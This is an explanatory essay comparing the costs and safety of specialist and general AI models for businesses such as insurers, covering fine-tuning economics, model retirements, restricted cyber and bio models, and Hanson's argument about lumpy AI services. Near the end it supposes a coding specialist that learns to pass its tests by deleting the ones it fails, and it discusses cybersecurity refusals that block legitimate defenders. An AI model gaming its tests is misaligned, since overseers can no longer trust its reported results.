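An insurer that pairs a specialist with a general assistant has to pay for both. The specialist usually costs less per call (one request and its answer), but the insurer also has to build it, test it, and rebuild it when its base model goes out of date. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed found model costs negligible compared with the pay of the experts whose time the models saved, so cheaper calls matter mainly for work done in very large volumes.

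### NVIDIA's case for small models

Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA make the best-known case for cheaper, narrower models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025). They argue that agents mostly repeat a few narrow tasks, so a small model fine-tuned for each task would be good enough. They call a model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion weights. By their figures, running a model with 70 to 175 billion weights takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computation as running one with 7 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller model takes a few GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip).

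They would keep large models for open conversation and general reasoning. For everything else, they outline a way to replace the large model one task at a time:

1. Record the agent's prompts, answers and tool calls, apart from its conversations with people.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove sensitive data.
3. Group the examples to find tasks that recur.
4. Choose a small model for each task.
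5. Fine-tune it on that task's examples, sometimes by distillation from the large model.
6. Retrain it periodically on new data.

This way, the insurer might discover that a third of its model calls only copy dates and amounts from invoices. None of the six steps checks whether fine-tuning has weakened the new model's refusals, so the insurer would have to add and pay for that test.

Belcak and colleagues consider several objections, including that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. They reply that the studies behind this claim leave out fine-tuning, and that agents break work into subtasks too simple to need deep understanding. Another objection is that large suppliers can run a general model more cheaply because they keep their machines busy, while a specialist's machine often sits idle and needs staff to look after it. They accept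 this as a valid view and say that "the jury is still out". They also concede that large models might stay dominant simply because the industry has already invested so much in them.

NVIDIA sells the chips that companies would buy to run their own small models, and the paper's examples include NVIDIA's own small models and software. The company also sells chips for the data centers that run large models, so it would profit either way. NVIDIA's page for the paper says the views are the researchers' own.

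### What later tests found

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tried this kind of replacement in Wactorz, a home-automation system already in use. They used small and mid-sized general models without fine-tuning them. Wactorz makes five kinds of call, which range from sorting a request into one of four categories to writing the code for a new automation. On 280 test cases, the best all-round local model did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 on four of the five. It was clearly worse at writing code, getting 40 of 50 cases right while Claude Sonnet 5 got all 50.

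The researchers then ran the whole system in a real home. With hosted models for every call, it handled 39 of 43 requests correctly and cost $2.47. With hosted models only for planning and writing code, it again handled 39, for $0.70. With local models alone, it handled 35. The savings were large because the easier calls were the expensive ones. In the earlier test, 81% of the spending on hosted models went on turning requests into device commands, because each call included a list of every device on the site.

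These figures exclude the cost of the local hardware, which the researchers received through an NVIDIA grant. One person judged the results. The study is good evidence that small models can do much of an agent's work, but it doesn't show that they need to be specialists.

It also found a safety problem that didn't show in the average scores. When users asked for a device that the site didn't have, one small model, Gemma4 E2B, issued a command anyway 87.2% of the time. Across all the models, 53 of the 70 commands issued in response to such requests named a real but wrong device, so software that only checked for valid device names would have let them through. The smallest model issued no such commands, but only because it returned an empty answer to every request. Large models can also fail this way. In the home test, the fully hosted system was asked to turn on the living-room lights when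 the door opened. The house had no door sensor, and the system switched on every light.

Other studies did fine-tune specialists, which cost much less to run. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) reports that a small model trained to extract information from contracts cost $0.018 a document, against $0.149 to $0.456 for frontier models. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and Evanini, 2026) reports that its banking model costs 20 to 50 times less than GPT-4.1. But Gattupalli notes in *Domain-Adapted Hybrid Mamba–Attention SLM for Legal Billing Review* that most of the evidence for cheap specialists comes from extracting single pieces of information, which is much simpler than deciding a claim.

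*Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) also includes the cost of building a specialist model. The model reads radiology reports and labels how recent a brain hemorrhage is. It got all the labels right in 85 of 100 test reports, and GPT-4o did so in 86. The specialist cost $0.00016 per report to run, compared with $0.0024 for GPT-4o. Labeling 2,000 training reports with GPT-4o and fine-tuning the model cost about $6, which the savings would cover over three years at roughly 900 reports a year.

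That $6 leaves out nearly all the human work. Doctors labeled 100 reports that the team used during fine-tuning. If the labeling had cost $5 a report, a figure invented for illustration, the $500 would raise the break-even from 900 reports a year to about 75,000. The researchers also ran 20 training experiments to find the best recipe, and including only those raises the original break-even to about 10,500 reports a year.

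### A frontier model's results at 7% of the cost

A company can cut its costs without training a specialist. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (December 2026), Nambiar ran a banking experiment that adapted the instructions to each model, because different models can fail in different ways when given the same instructions. In one setting, the system also passed difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured success and the full cost of running the models under three budgets, using tasks held back for the final test. At 7% of the inference cost, work that costs $1,000 with a frontier model would cost $70.

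The figure excludes developers' time. If adapting the instructions took ten days at $800 a day, the company would have to replace about $8,600 of frontier-model use before it saved anything. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark provides that, but an insurer may not learn that it wrongly rejected a claim until the customer appeals, if ever.

Instructions can make a large difference. LangChain adapted the instructions and tools in its agent software to two frontier models and tested the models on difficult tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex's score rose from 33% to 53%, and Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 43% to 53%.

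Other methods also divide the work between a cheap model and an expensive one without training either. *Inference-Time Distillation* describes a system that shows the cheap model examples of the expensive model's work and switches to the expensive model when the cheap one gives inconsistent answers to the same question. The system matched the expensive model's accuracy at 2.5 times lower cost on one benchmark, but on another it kept only 79% of the accuracy at 3.5 times lower cost. *Delegent* (2026) leaves a frontier model in charge of each task and sends the work of its helper agents to a small local model. Since neither method trains a model, the company can switch to a newer one without rebuilding anything. But neither method makes the models narrower, so any safety benefit has to come from restricting their permissions.

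### When a specialist pays for itself

Suppose a general model costs the insurer $0.02 a call and a specialist costs $0.002. The specialist escalates 10% of cases to the general model, and the insurer pays for both calls. Building and testing the specialist costs $40,000. The average saving is:

0.02 − 0.002 − (0.10 × 0.02) = $0.016 a call

The insurer recovers its $40,000 after 40,000 / 0.016 = 2.5 million calls. The table shows how that number changes under less favorable conditions.

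| Conditions | Saving per call | Calls needed to recover $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $0.016 | 2.5 million |
| 30% of cases escalated | $0.012 | 3.3 million |
| General model's price halves | $0.007 | 5.7 million |
| Both | $0.005 | 8 million |

The specialist in the original example costs $40,000 to build and saves $16,000 a year at a million calls a year, so without rebuilding it pays for itself in two and a half years. If the insurer has to rebuild it every year at full cost, it never pays for itself at that volume. The insurer would need 2.5 million calls a year to break even.

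An insurer with 1,000 claims a month, the size used in earlier examples, shouldn't build a specialist to save money. Even at ten calls a claim, it would make only 120,000 calls a year and save $1,920. Recovering the $40,000 would take almost 21 years.

A fall in the frontier price has the largest effect in the table, and it's quite likely. Hess (2026) reported in July that OpenAI engineers had found a way to halve the company's cost of running its models (*OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half*), though OpenAI doesn't have to pass the saving on to customers. Many customers already pay far less than the list price because suppliers discount text they have recently processed, such as a policy manual that the insurer includes in every call. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), this discount cut the bill for Claude by 88.6%. The same cut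 would reduce the insurer's $0.02 to about $0.0023 and leave almost nothing for a specialist to save, unless the specialist became cheaper too.

The specialist's price of $0.002 per call also depends on how busy its hardware is. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) uses a rate of $6.98 an hour for one GPU in a shared machine. That comes to about $61,000 a year, whether the GPU is working or idle. The GPU would have to handle around 30 million calls a year, nearly one every second, to bring the cost down to $0.002 each.

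Owning hardware looks more economical when the alternative is expensive. *Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management* (2026) calculates that a company's own GPU for analyzing images becomes cheaper than GPT-4o at 8 queries an hour, but cheaper than a hosted open model only at 309 queries an hour. An insurer should therefore compare the specialist's cost with that of a cheap general model as well as the best one.

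One way to keep a GPU busy is to run many specialists as adapters on a single base model, so they share the same machine. This is probably the cheapest way to run 40 specialists. But the base model keeps its general abilities, so deployers trying to save money have a reason to choose specialists that are hardly narrower than the general model.

### What mistakes cost

A price per call leaves out the cost of failure. As *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) notes, a company has to repeat a failed task or hand it to a person. In one comparison in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), moving an agent from a small model to a large one cost an extra $0.027 a task and raised the success rate by 26.7 percentage points. Each additional success cost about 10 cents. If an employee earning $30 an hour needs five minutes to finish a failed task, that costs $2.50, so the large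 model saves much more than its extra cost.

Mistakes that nobody notices at first can cost even more. Suppose each wrong decision by the fraud checker eventually costs the insurer $20 in staff time. If the specialist makes eight more such mistakes per 10,000 calls than the general model, they cancel the whole saving of $0.016 a call, even before counting the harm to customers.

The same calculation can favor a more accurate specialist. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) works out when fine-tuning is cheaper than paying for a hosted model, but notes that its formula leaves out the value of better accuracy. Including that value would make fine-tuning worthwhile in more cases where errors are expensive.

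### Rebuilding for a new base model

A company that fine-tunes a supplier's model can't control how long the fine-tuned model stays available. OpenAI is withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning, and it shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base models. It will shut down GPT-5.4 nano, a small model released in March 2026, on April 1, 2027. Microsoft retires most of the OpenAI models it sells 12 to 18 months after release, though it lets customers use fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 for a year after it retires the base model.

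The insurer may not be able to attach its old adapter to the new base model. *Heirloom* (2026), a paper on personalized models on phones, describes an upgrade in which the new model has fewer layers and a different vocabulary, so the old adapter doesn't fit.

Even an adapter that fits a new model may work badly on it. In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) moved adapters from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, which has the same design. The average score on commonsense questions fell from 84.1 to 69.1, whereas an adapter trained on the new model scored 85.1. On school math problems, accuracy fell from 81% to 40%. But on one programming test, the transferred adapter did better than it had on the old model, so a company can't predict the effect without testing.

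Gu and colleagues reduced the damage by randomly disabling parts of the base model during fine-tuning, which made the adapter less dependent on details that an update might change. This brought the commonsense score back to 84.3. The method works when the developer updates an existing model, but not when they train a new generation from scratch.

Retraining an adapter is fairly cheap. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which it takes about four GPU-hours, and presents a method that reuses the old adapter to retrain up to 8.9 times faster. That matters to a supplier with 2,000 adapters, which would otherwise need 8,000 GPU-hours after every update. An insurer with 40 adapters would need 160 GPU-hours, or $320 at an assumed $2 an hour. Testing those 40 specialists took 400 working days in the earlier example, which would cost $200,000 at $500 a day, so faster training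 would hardly change the insurer's total cost.

A company can avoid forced rebuilding by running an open model on its own machines. Mansuri and colleagues list this as an advantage of their radiology model, which a hospital could keep unchanged for as long as it liked. They compared it with GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI will shut down in January 2027. A hospital that relied on GPT-4o would have to test a replacement.

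### Who pays for safety testing

The developer of a general assistant can spread the cost of safety tests over all its customers, while a company with its own specialist model has to pay the full cost itself.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports the cost of searching for biases that models don't mention when they explain their decisions. Testing seven models on three datasets cost $5,043 in model use, or about $720 per model, with the cost of preparing the data spread across all seven. At that rate, an insurer would pay about $29,000 to test 40 specialist models. The developer of a general assistant would pay about $720 to test it, or 7 cents per customer if the assistant had 10,000 business customers.

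A full safety evaluation costs much more, mainly because it takes experts' time. Suppose it costs $200,000. If a general assistant has 10,000 customers, that is $20 each. If the insurer paid for the same evaluation of its fraud specialist, its $40,000 project would cost $240,000, and the break-even would rise from 2.5 million calls to 15 million. The insurer would be strongly tempted to skip the evaluation, so a specialist that looks cheap may not have been examined closely.

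The insurer could reasonably do less checking if the specialist had no tools and could return only a number. Five days of checking the specialist's refusals, at $500 a day, would raise the break-even point to just under 2.7 million calls, and the insurer would have to repeat the check after each rebuild. It would still have to pay to test either kind of model on its own claims.

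## Whether the market favors one general model

Developers make the same calculation as the insurer, but they can spread their costs over thousands of customers. Suppose the main training of a model costs $500 million and preparing it for one job costs another $5 million. A developer covering ten jobs pays $550 million if all ten share the main training, and $5.05 billion if it trains a separate model from scratch for each.

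That explains why specialists tend to share a base model, but a developer has other reasons to sell one product instead of ten. Each product needs its own tests, documentation and support. Customers have to learn which model suits which job, and many don't want to. A lot of work also requires more than one specialty. If someone asks to move a button on a web page, the model has to understand the request, write the code, open the page in a browser and check that the button moved, but a model that could only write code would do just one of those steps.

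### Hanson's question about lumps

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson responded to Drexler's proposal for a world of many narrow AI services by asking how strong these pressures would be. Hanson calls a service lumpy if it covers a large set of tasks that would be much less efficient to split up. If the lumps are small, many narrow services are the cheapest arrangement as well as the safer one, and competition should produce them. If the lumps are large, somebody has to pay extra to keep services narrow.

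Hanson compared this with the old economic question of whether a firm should make something itself or buy it from another firm. Making it tends to be better when the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when it is hard to write a good contract with an outsider. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected one firm to dominate each industry, and those firms to merge into a few that ran almost everything. Most scholars today don't think firms would grow that large even without regulation. Hanson thought people who worried about AI were overestimating unification in much the same way.

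The insurer could easily buy fraud scores under a contract that sets a price per claim and a required accuracy on 1,000 test claims. A contract for dealing with whatever a customer's letter brings up would be much harder to write.

The critics Hanson quotes thought the lumps would be large. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected separate services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computing power. But he thought a single system trained on the whole task would eventually do better at most tasks, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Peter McCluskey gave the example of curing cancer. If people have to break the problem into narrow goals and check each one, the cure might arrive hours or months later than it would from a unified agent. Hanson replied that even the best machine learning systems of the time had a lot of internal structure,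 and that larger ones would need more.

For work with language, Shah's prediction has held up better so far. But Hanson's comparison separates how many tasks one model does from how many tasks one company controls. General models have taken on many tasks, but their suppliers haven't merged into one firm. An insurer that rents a general model is still buying from outside and can choose among several suppliers.

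### How OpenAI absorbed its coding specialist

OpenAI has alternated between separate coding models and general ones. It shut down its first coding model, Codex, in 2023 in favor of general models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*. It revived the name in May 2025 for a coding model based on its general model o3. In March 2026, it released GPT-5.4, a general model that took over the work of GPT-5.3-Codex, released about a month earlier. The table gives OpenAI's own results, with the previous general model, GPT-5.2, for comparison.

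| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 57.7% | 56.8% | 55.6% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 75.1% | 77.3% | 62.2% |
| Office work in 44 occupations (GDPval) | 83.0% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Spreadsheets for investment banking | 87.3% | 79.3% | 68.4% |

The general model and the specialist were about even on coding, where each was slightly ahead on one of the two tests. The general model was 12 points ahead on office work. A customer who used a model for both kinds of work had little reason to keep the specialist.

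The coding model was also good at work other than coding. It matched GPT-5.2 on office work and beat it by almost 11 points on banking spreadsheets. OpenAI was therefore merging two broad models, so the results are weak evidence of how a general model would compare with one that could only write code.

OpenAI said it wanted to simplify the choice between models in its coding software. In April, Romain Huet, its head of developer experience, confirmed that there was "no separate coding line anymore", in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. On July 23, OpenAI shut down five older coding models, along with its specialized models for web search, long research tasks and operating a computer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommends general models as replacements for all of them. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.3-Codex on April 1, 2027.

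Companies that build on a specialized version also get less warning before it is retired. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but only three months for specialized variants. A company that needs four months to test a replacement could therefore run out of time if it relies on a specialized variant.

Merging the models put GPT-5.4 in the same "High" category for cybersecurity as the coding model under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rates models' dangerous abilities. An insurer that uses GPT-5.4 to summarize letters therefore gets serious hacking ability it doesn't need, and relies on OpenAI's monitoring and blocking to keep anyone from using that ability.

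A dangerous ability in one area can also delay a general model for everyone, including customers who want it for contracts or spreadsheets. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying its next model, Astra, because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

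OpenAI is also withdrawing the service that let customers make their own specialists from its models. It did this in stages:

- From May 7, 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start.
- From July 2, organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days lost access to new training.
- From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers won't be able to train new models either.

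This is a large change from 2024, when OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reported hundreds of thousands of fine-tuned models. In 2025, OpenAI was still telling businesses that a standard GPT model was like a store-bought suit and a fine-tuned model was like a tailored one.

OpenAI gave its reasons in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It said newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and producing the right format, writing instructions is now cheaper and faster, and fewer uses require fine-tuning. This fits the surveys in which most teams did not fine-tune. But OpenAI also benefits if all its customers use the same few models, because it no longer has to store and run their separate versions. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom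 Sawers quotes, thinks fine-tuning works but has become too expensive, risky and slow for both suppliers and users.

Companies can still fine-tune some models from other suppliers, including Google and Anthropic, through cloud services. Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for existing customers in February. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) mentions hundreds of customers who had used such models heavily, which suggests that a committed minority wants them.

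Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that monitors AI systems, says a few companies with their own machine learning teams are training models more than ever, such as the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Devin. Voss says everyone else is instead improving the instructions, tools and tests around a model.

### What the large developers sell now

The three leading American developers now each sell a few general models, plus some separate models for particular kinds of work. The table draws on OpenAI's *All models* and Anthropic's *Models overview* as of November 2026, and on Google's list from October.

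| Developer | Main general models | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Images, speech, cybersecurity, life sciences |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | None in the main range |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash and smaller Gemini models | Images, speech, video, music, robotics |

The general models differ in ability, speed and price rather than in subject. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, while Claude Haiku 5.5 costs as little as $0.10. Anthropic recommends Haiku for large volumes of simple work, such as sorting requests and extracting information. An insurer that might once have trained a specialist model for those jobs to save money can now buy a cheap general model instead.

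Most of the separate models handle a different form of input or output, such as speech or pictures, rather than a profession. None of the three developers lists a model for insurance or accounting. Google and OpenAI have each shut down a specialized model for operating a computer. The main exceptions are cybersecurity and the life sciences, where the developers had a reason other than cost for offering separate models.

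### Restricted models for cybersecurity and biology

Once a general model can hack, its developer has to make it refuse many requests about hacking. These refusals also block people who defend computer systems, who often need to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Many had complained about refusals, according to Axios. In August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a fine-tuned version of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol, to defenders it had vetted.

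OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5% of requests for advanced techniques, such as getting around a login, while the specialist carried out 95.0%. Removing the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol raised its rate only to 2.0%, so nearly all of its refusals came from the model itself.

The specialist didn't consistently outperform the general model. It was better at turning known weaknesses into working attacks and at finding new weaknesses. It did worse on a test that also judged the written report, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. It also did worse on a harder attack test with a limit of 300 steps, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit.

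This specialist is less safe than the general model in the wrong hands, because OpenAI built it partly to refuse less. The protection comes from limits on permission scope, including who can use the model. OpenAI checks customers' identities, monitors their use and, since September, has required individual users to have a physical security key. It also advises them to run the model in an isolated environment away from sensitive systems.

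Google's cybersecurity model had a clearer advantage. UC Today's *Google Previews Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* reports that the model found 55 confirmed problems in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, while the general model it was based on found 47 when Google ran each the same number of times. Google offered the model only to governments and trusted partners, and has since offered a successor on similar terms.

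In June 2026, Anthropic released one general model rather than a specialist. It comes in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved organizations. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* describes the two as identical, except that Fable doesn't respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or copying the model through distillation, and gives worse answers about building advanced AI. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* attributes the difference to safety classifiers, separate programs that screen the public version. Both versions cost the same, so approved customers pay nothing extra for the wider range of uses.

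OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that its restricted specialist did better than GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 kinds of research task, with the largest gain in designing the DNA and enzymes for a cloning experiment. A laboratory would have had no reason to prefer the specialist for the other five. OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind to approved American organizations and opened it to approved organizations worldwide in September.

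Some specialist models therefore remain on the market for dangerous subjects, mainly to give selected people abilities that everyone else's model refuses to use. This does not give an ordinary insurer a narrower model.

### Companies that customize open models

Companies that want their own specialist can still start from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, effective and easy to customize. Examples in The Record's coverage of the report included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor.

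In *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, a Financial Times column published in Arabic, Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026) describe two such projects and warn that earlier specialists said to equal the best general models had often equaled only the previous generation. Something similar happened to Harvey, the legal AI company. It and a partner ran the Chinese model Kimi 2.6 on legal tasks, discarded its wrong answers and retrained it on the correct ones. The model's performance improved by almost 40% and reached the level of the leading models at one-eleventh of the cost. But a few days before the results came out, Anthropic released a new Opus model that took the lead again, so Harvey's model was still cheaper but no longer level with the best.

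The investment firm Bridgewater may keep its advantage for longer. Its experts first wrote detailed instructions for a model, but accuracy stalled below 80%. Written instructions can capture only what experts can put into words. The firm then worked with Thinking Machines, an AI company, to fine-tune the Chinese model Qwen3-235B on how Bridgewater's investors approach problems. Accuracy rose to 85%, at one-fourteenth of the cost of the leading general models. The specialist also made about 30% fewer errors than those models, which implies 15 errors per 100 answers compared with about 21 for them.

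Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think this lead could last because Bridgewater's methods are secret, so they aren't in anyone else's training data. This resembles Hanson's reason for making something instead of buying it. Bridgewater can't easily specify in a contract how its investors think, and it wouldn't want a supplier to sell that knowledge to competitors. Most of the insurer's claims work is less distinctive. A water-damage claim looks much the same at any company, although the insurer's fraud investigators might know patterns that nobody else does.

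Customization divides the market among more owners, but it doesn't necessarily make the models narrow. Bridgewater's specialist began as a broad model with 235 billion weights and probably kept most of its general abilities. Choosing an open model makes a firm less dependent on one supplier, which can help when a supplier retires a model or a government restricts it. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor note that the United States briefly restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models.

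### Microsoft's case for domain-specific superintelligence

At least one large company has argued for narrower AI for safety reasons. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, set out "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", in contrast to unlimited, highly autonomous ones. The American Bazaar reported that Suleyman was not pursuing an "infinitely capable generalist" because he doubted that people could control autonomous, self-improving machines.

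He said that specialist models could outperform people at tasks such as designing molecules and improving battery storage while posing virtually no existential risk. Such models resemble AlphaFold, which is safe largely because it lacks other abilities.

Other parts of the plan fit less well. The new team would start with medical diagnosis, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Charts Ambitious AI Vision Beyond OpenAI*. A system that diagnoses patients from their own accounts has to understand ordinary language and a good deal about people's lives. In his essay, republished by interest.co.nz, Suleyman also imagines AI companions that ease the mental load of daily life, which is a very broad job. "Domain-specific" in this plan seems to describe what a system is for, so Microsoft would still have to show what else each system could do.

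Microsoft sells Copilot, the general assistant that AXA gave to its whole workforce, even though Suleyman argues for narrower systems. His argument shows that a developer can want such systems for safety, but not that customers will choose them.

### Training specialists and then merging them

Some developers train specialists without selling them. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this method in its 2025 technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2*. It started with one base model and used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in six areas, including mathematics, programming and searching for information. DeepSeek then trained one general model on examples that the specialists produced in their own areas. The general model was slightly worse than the specialists at first, but further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

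Cohere, a Canadian developer, merged the weights of specialist models in *Command A* (2025). The simplest way to merge weights is to average them. For example, a weight of 0.80 in the coding specialist and 1.00 in the mathematics specialist becomes 0.90 in the merged model. The specialists generally need to have started from the same model. Otherwise, weights in the same position may do unrelated things, and their average would be meaningless.

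Merging makes it harder to judge specialization by which models customers buy. A general model may be winning customers partly because narrow training worked so well during its development. Narrow training improves a skill and merging adds that skill to a general model, so customers benefit without having to choose a model for each job, but they lose any protection that a narrow model might have offered.

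Merging could also spread a fault. Suppose a programming specialist learns to pass its tests by deleting the ones it fails. If a developer trains the general model on examples of the specialist's work, the general model might learn to cheat on other tasks too, such as filling in claim forms. Research on emergent misalignment makes this plausible, although those experiments mostly used deliberately bad data. A developer that merges through examples can at least search them for cheating before training, whereas one that averages the models' weights has to look for the fault in the finished model.

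### Whether buyers pay for safety

Companies show little sign of paying more for a model because it can do less. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose the most capable models they could get and restricted them with external controls. Buyers of cybersecurity models wanted fewer refusals. Harvey and Bridgewater customized their models for accuracy and cost.

One reason is that much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose the insurer's general assistant has a 1% chance each year of leaking 50,000 customers' files, and tighter limits would cut that chance to 0.2% at a cost of $40,000 a year. If a leak costs the insurer $20 per customer, or $1 million in total, the limits save it an average of $8,000 a year, so it would lose money by adopting them. If the law made the insurer pay $200 per customer, the average saving would be $80,000 a year, and the limits would save more than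 they cost.

Liability of this kind would favor the cheapest way to prevent leaks, which would often be limiting the files the assistant can open rather than using a specialist model. It would favor a specialist mainly where the model's lack of some ability prevents a harm that permissions can't, such as manipulative letters to customers the model is supposed to contact.

Regulation can also favor narrow purposes. The EU's draft guidelines give a health insurer a reason to keep fraud detection separate from pricing, though the insurer could do this by running the same general model separately for each task. Rules with high fixed costs could even help the largest suppliers, which can spread those costs over more customers. Hanson listed regulatory compliance costs among the things that encourage large technology firms, along with shared patent pools and taxes on dealings between firms but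 not within them. He thought people who fear large AI firms should prioritize reducing these factors.

Governments can influence the market more directly as customers. The House chairs recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Because that rule would select models by country of origin, it would exclude even a harmless Chinese specialist model while allowing a broad American one.

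A purchasing rule that favors narrow models would need a test, because any supplier can call its product domain-specific. An agency buying a model to sort benefit claims could ask for its scores on 50 tasks outside that role, such as writing a program that copies files from another computer. It could then have an independent laboratory briefly fine-tune the model on similar tasks and test it again. If the supplier had only hidden those abilities, they would probably show up in the second test. A supplier that had trained a small model on claims alone could use the results to show buyers that its model is narrow, which it can't easily prove today.
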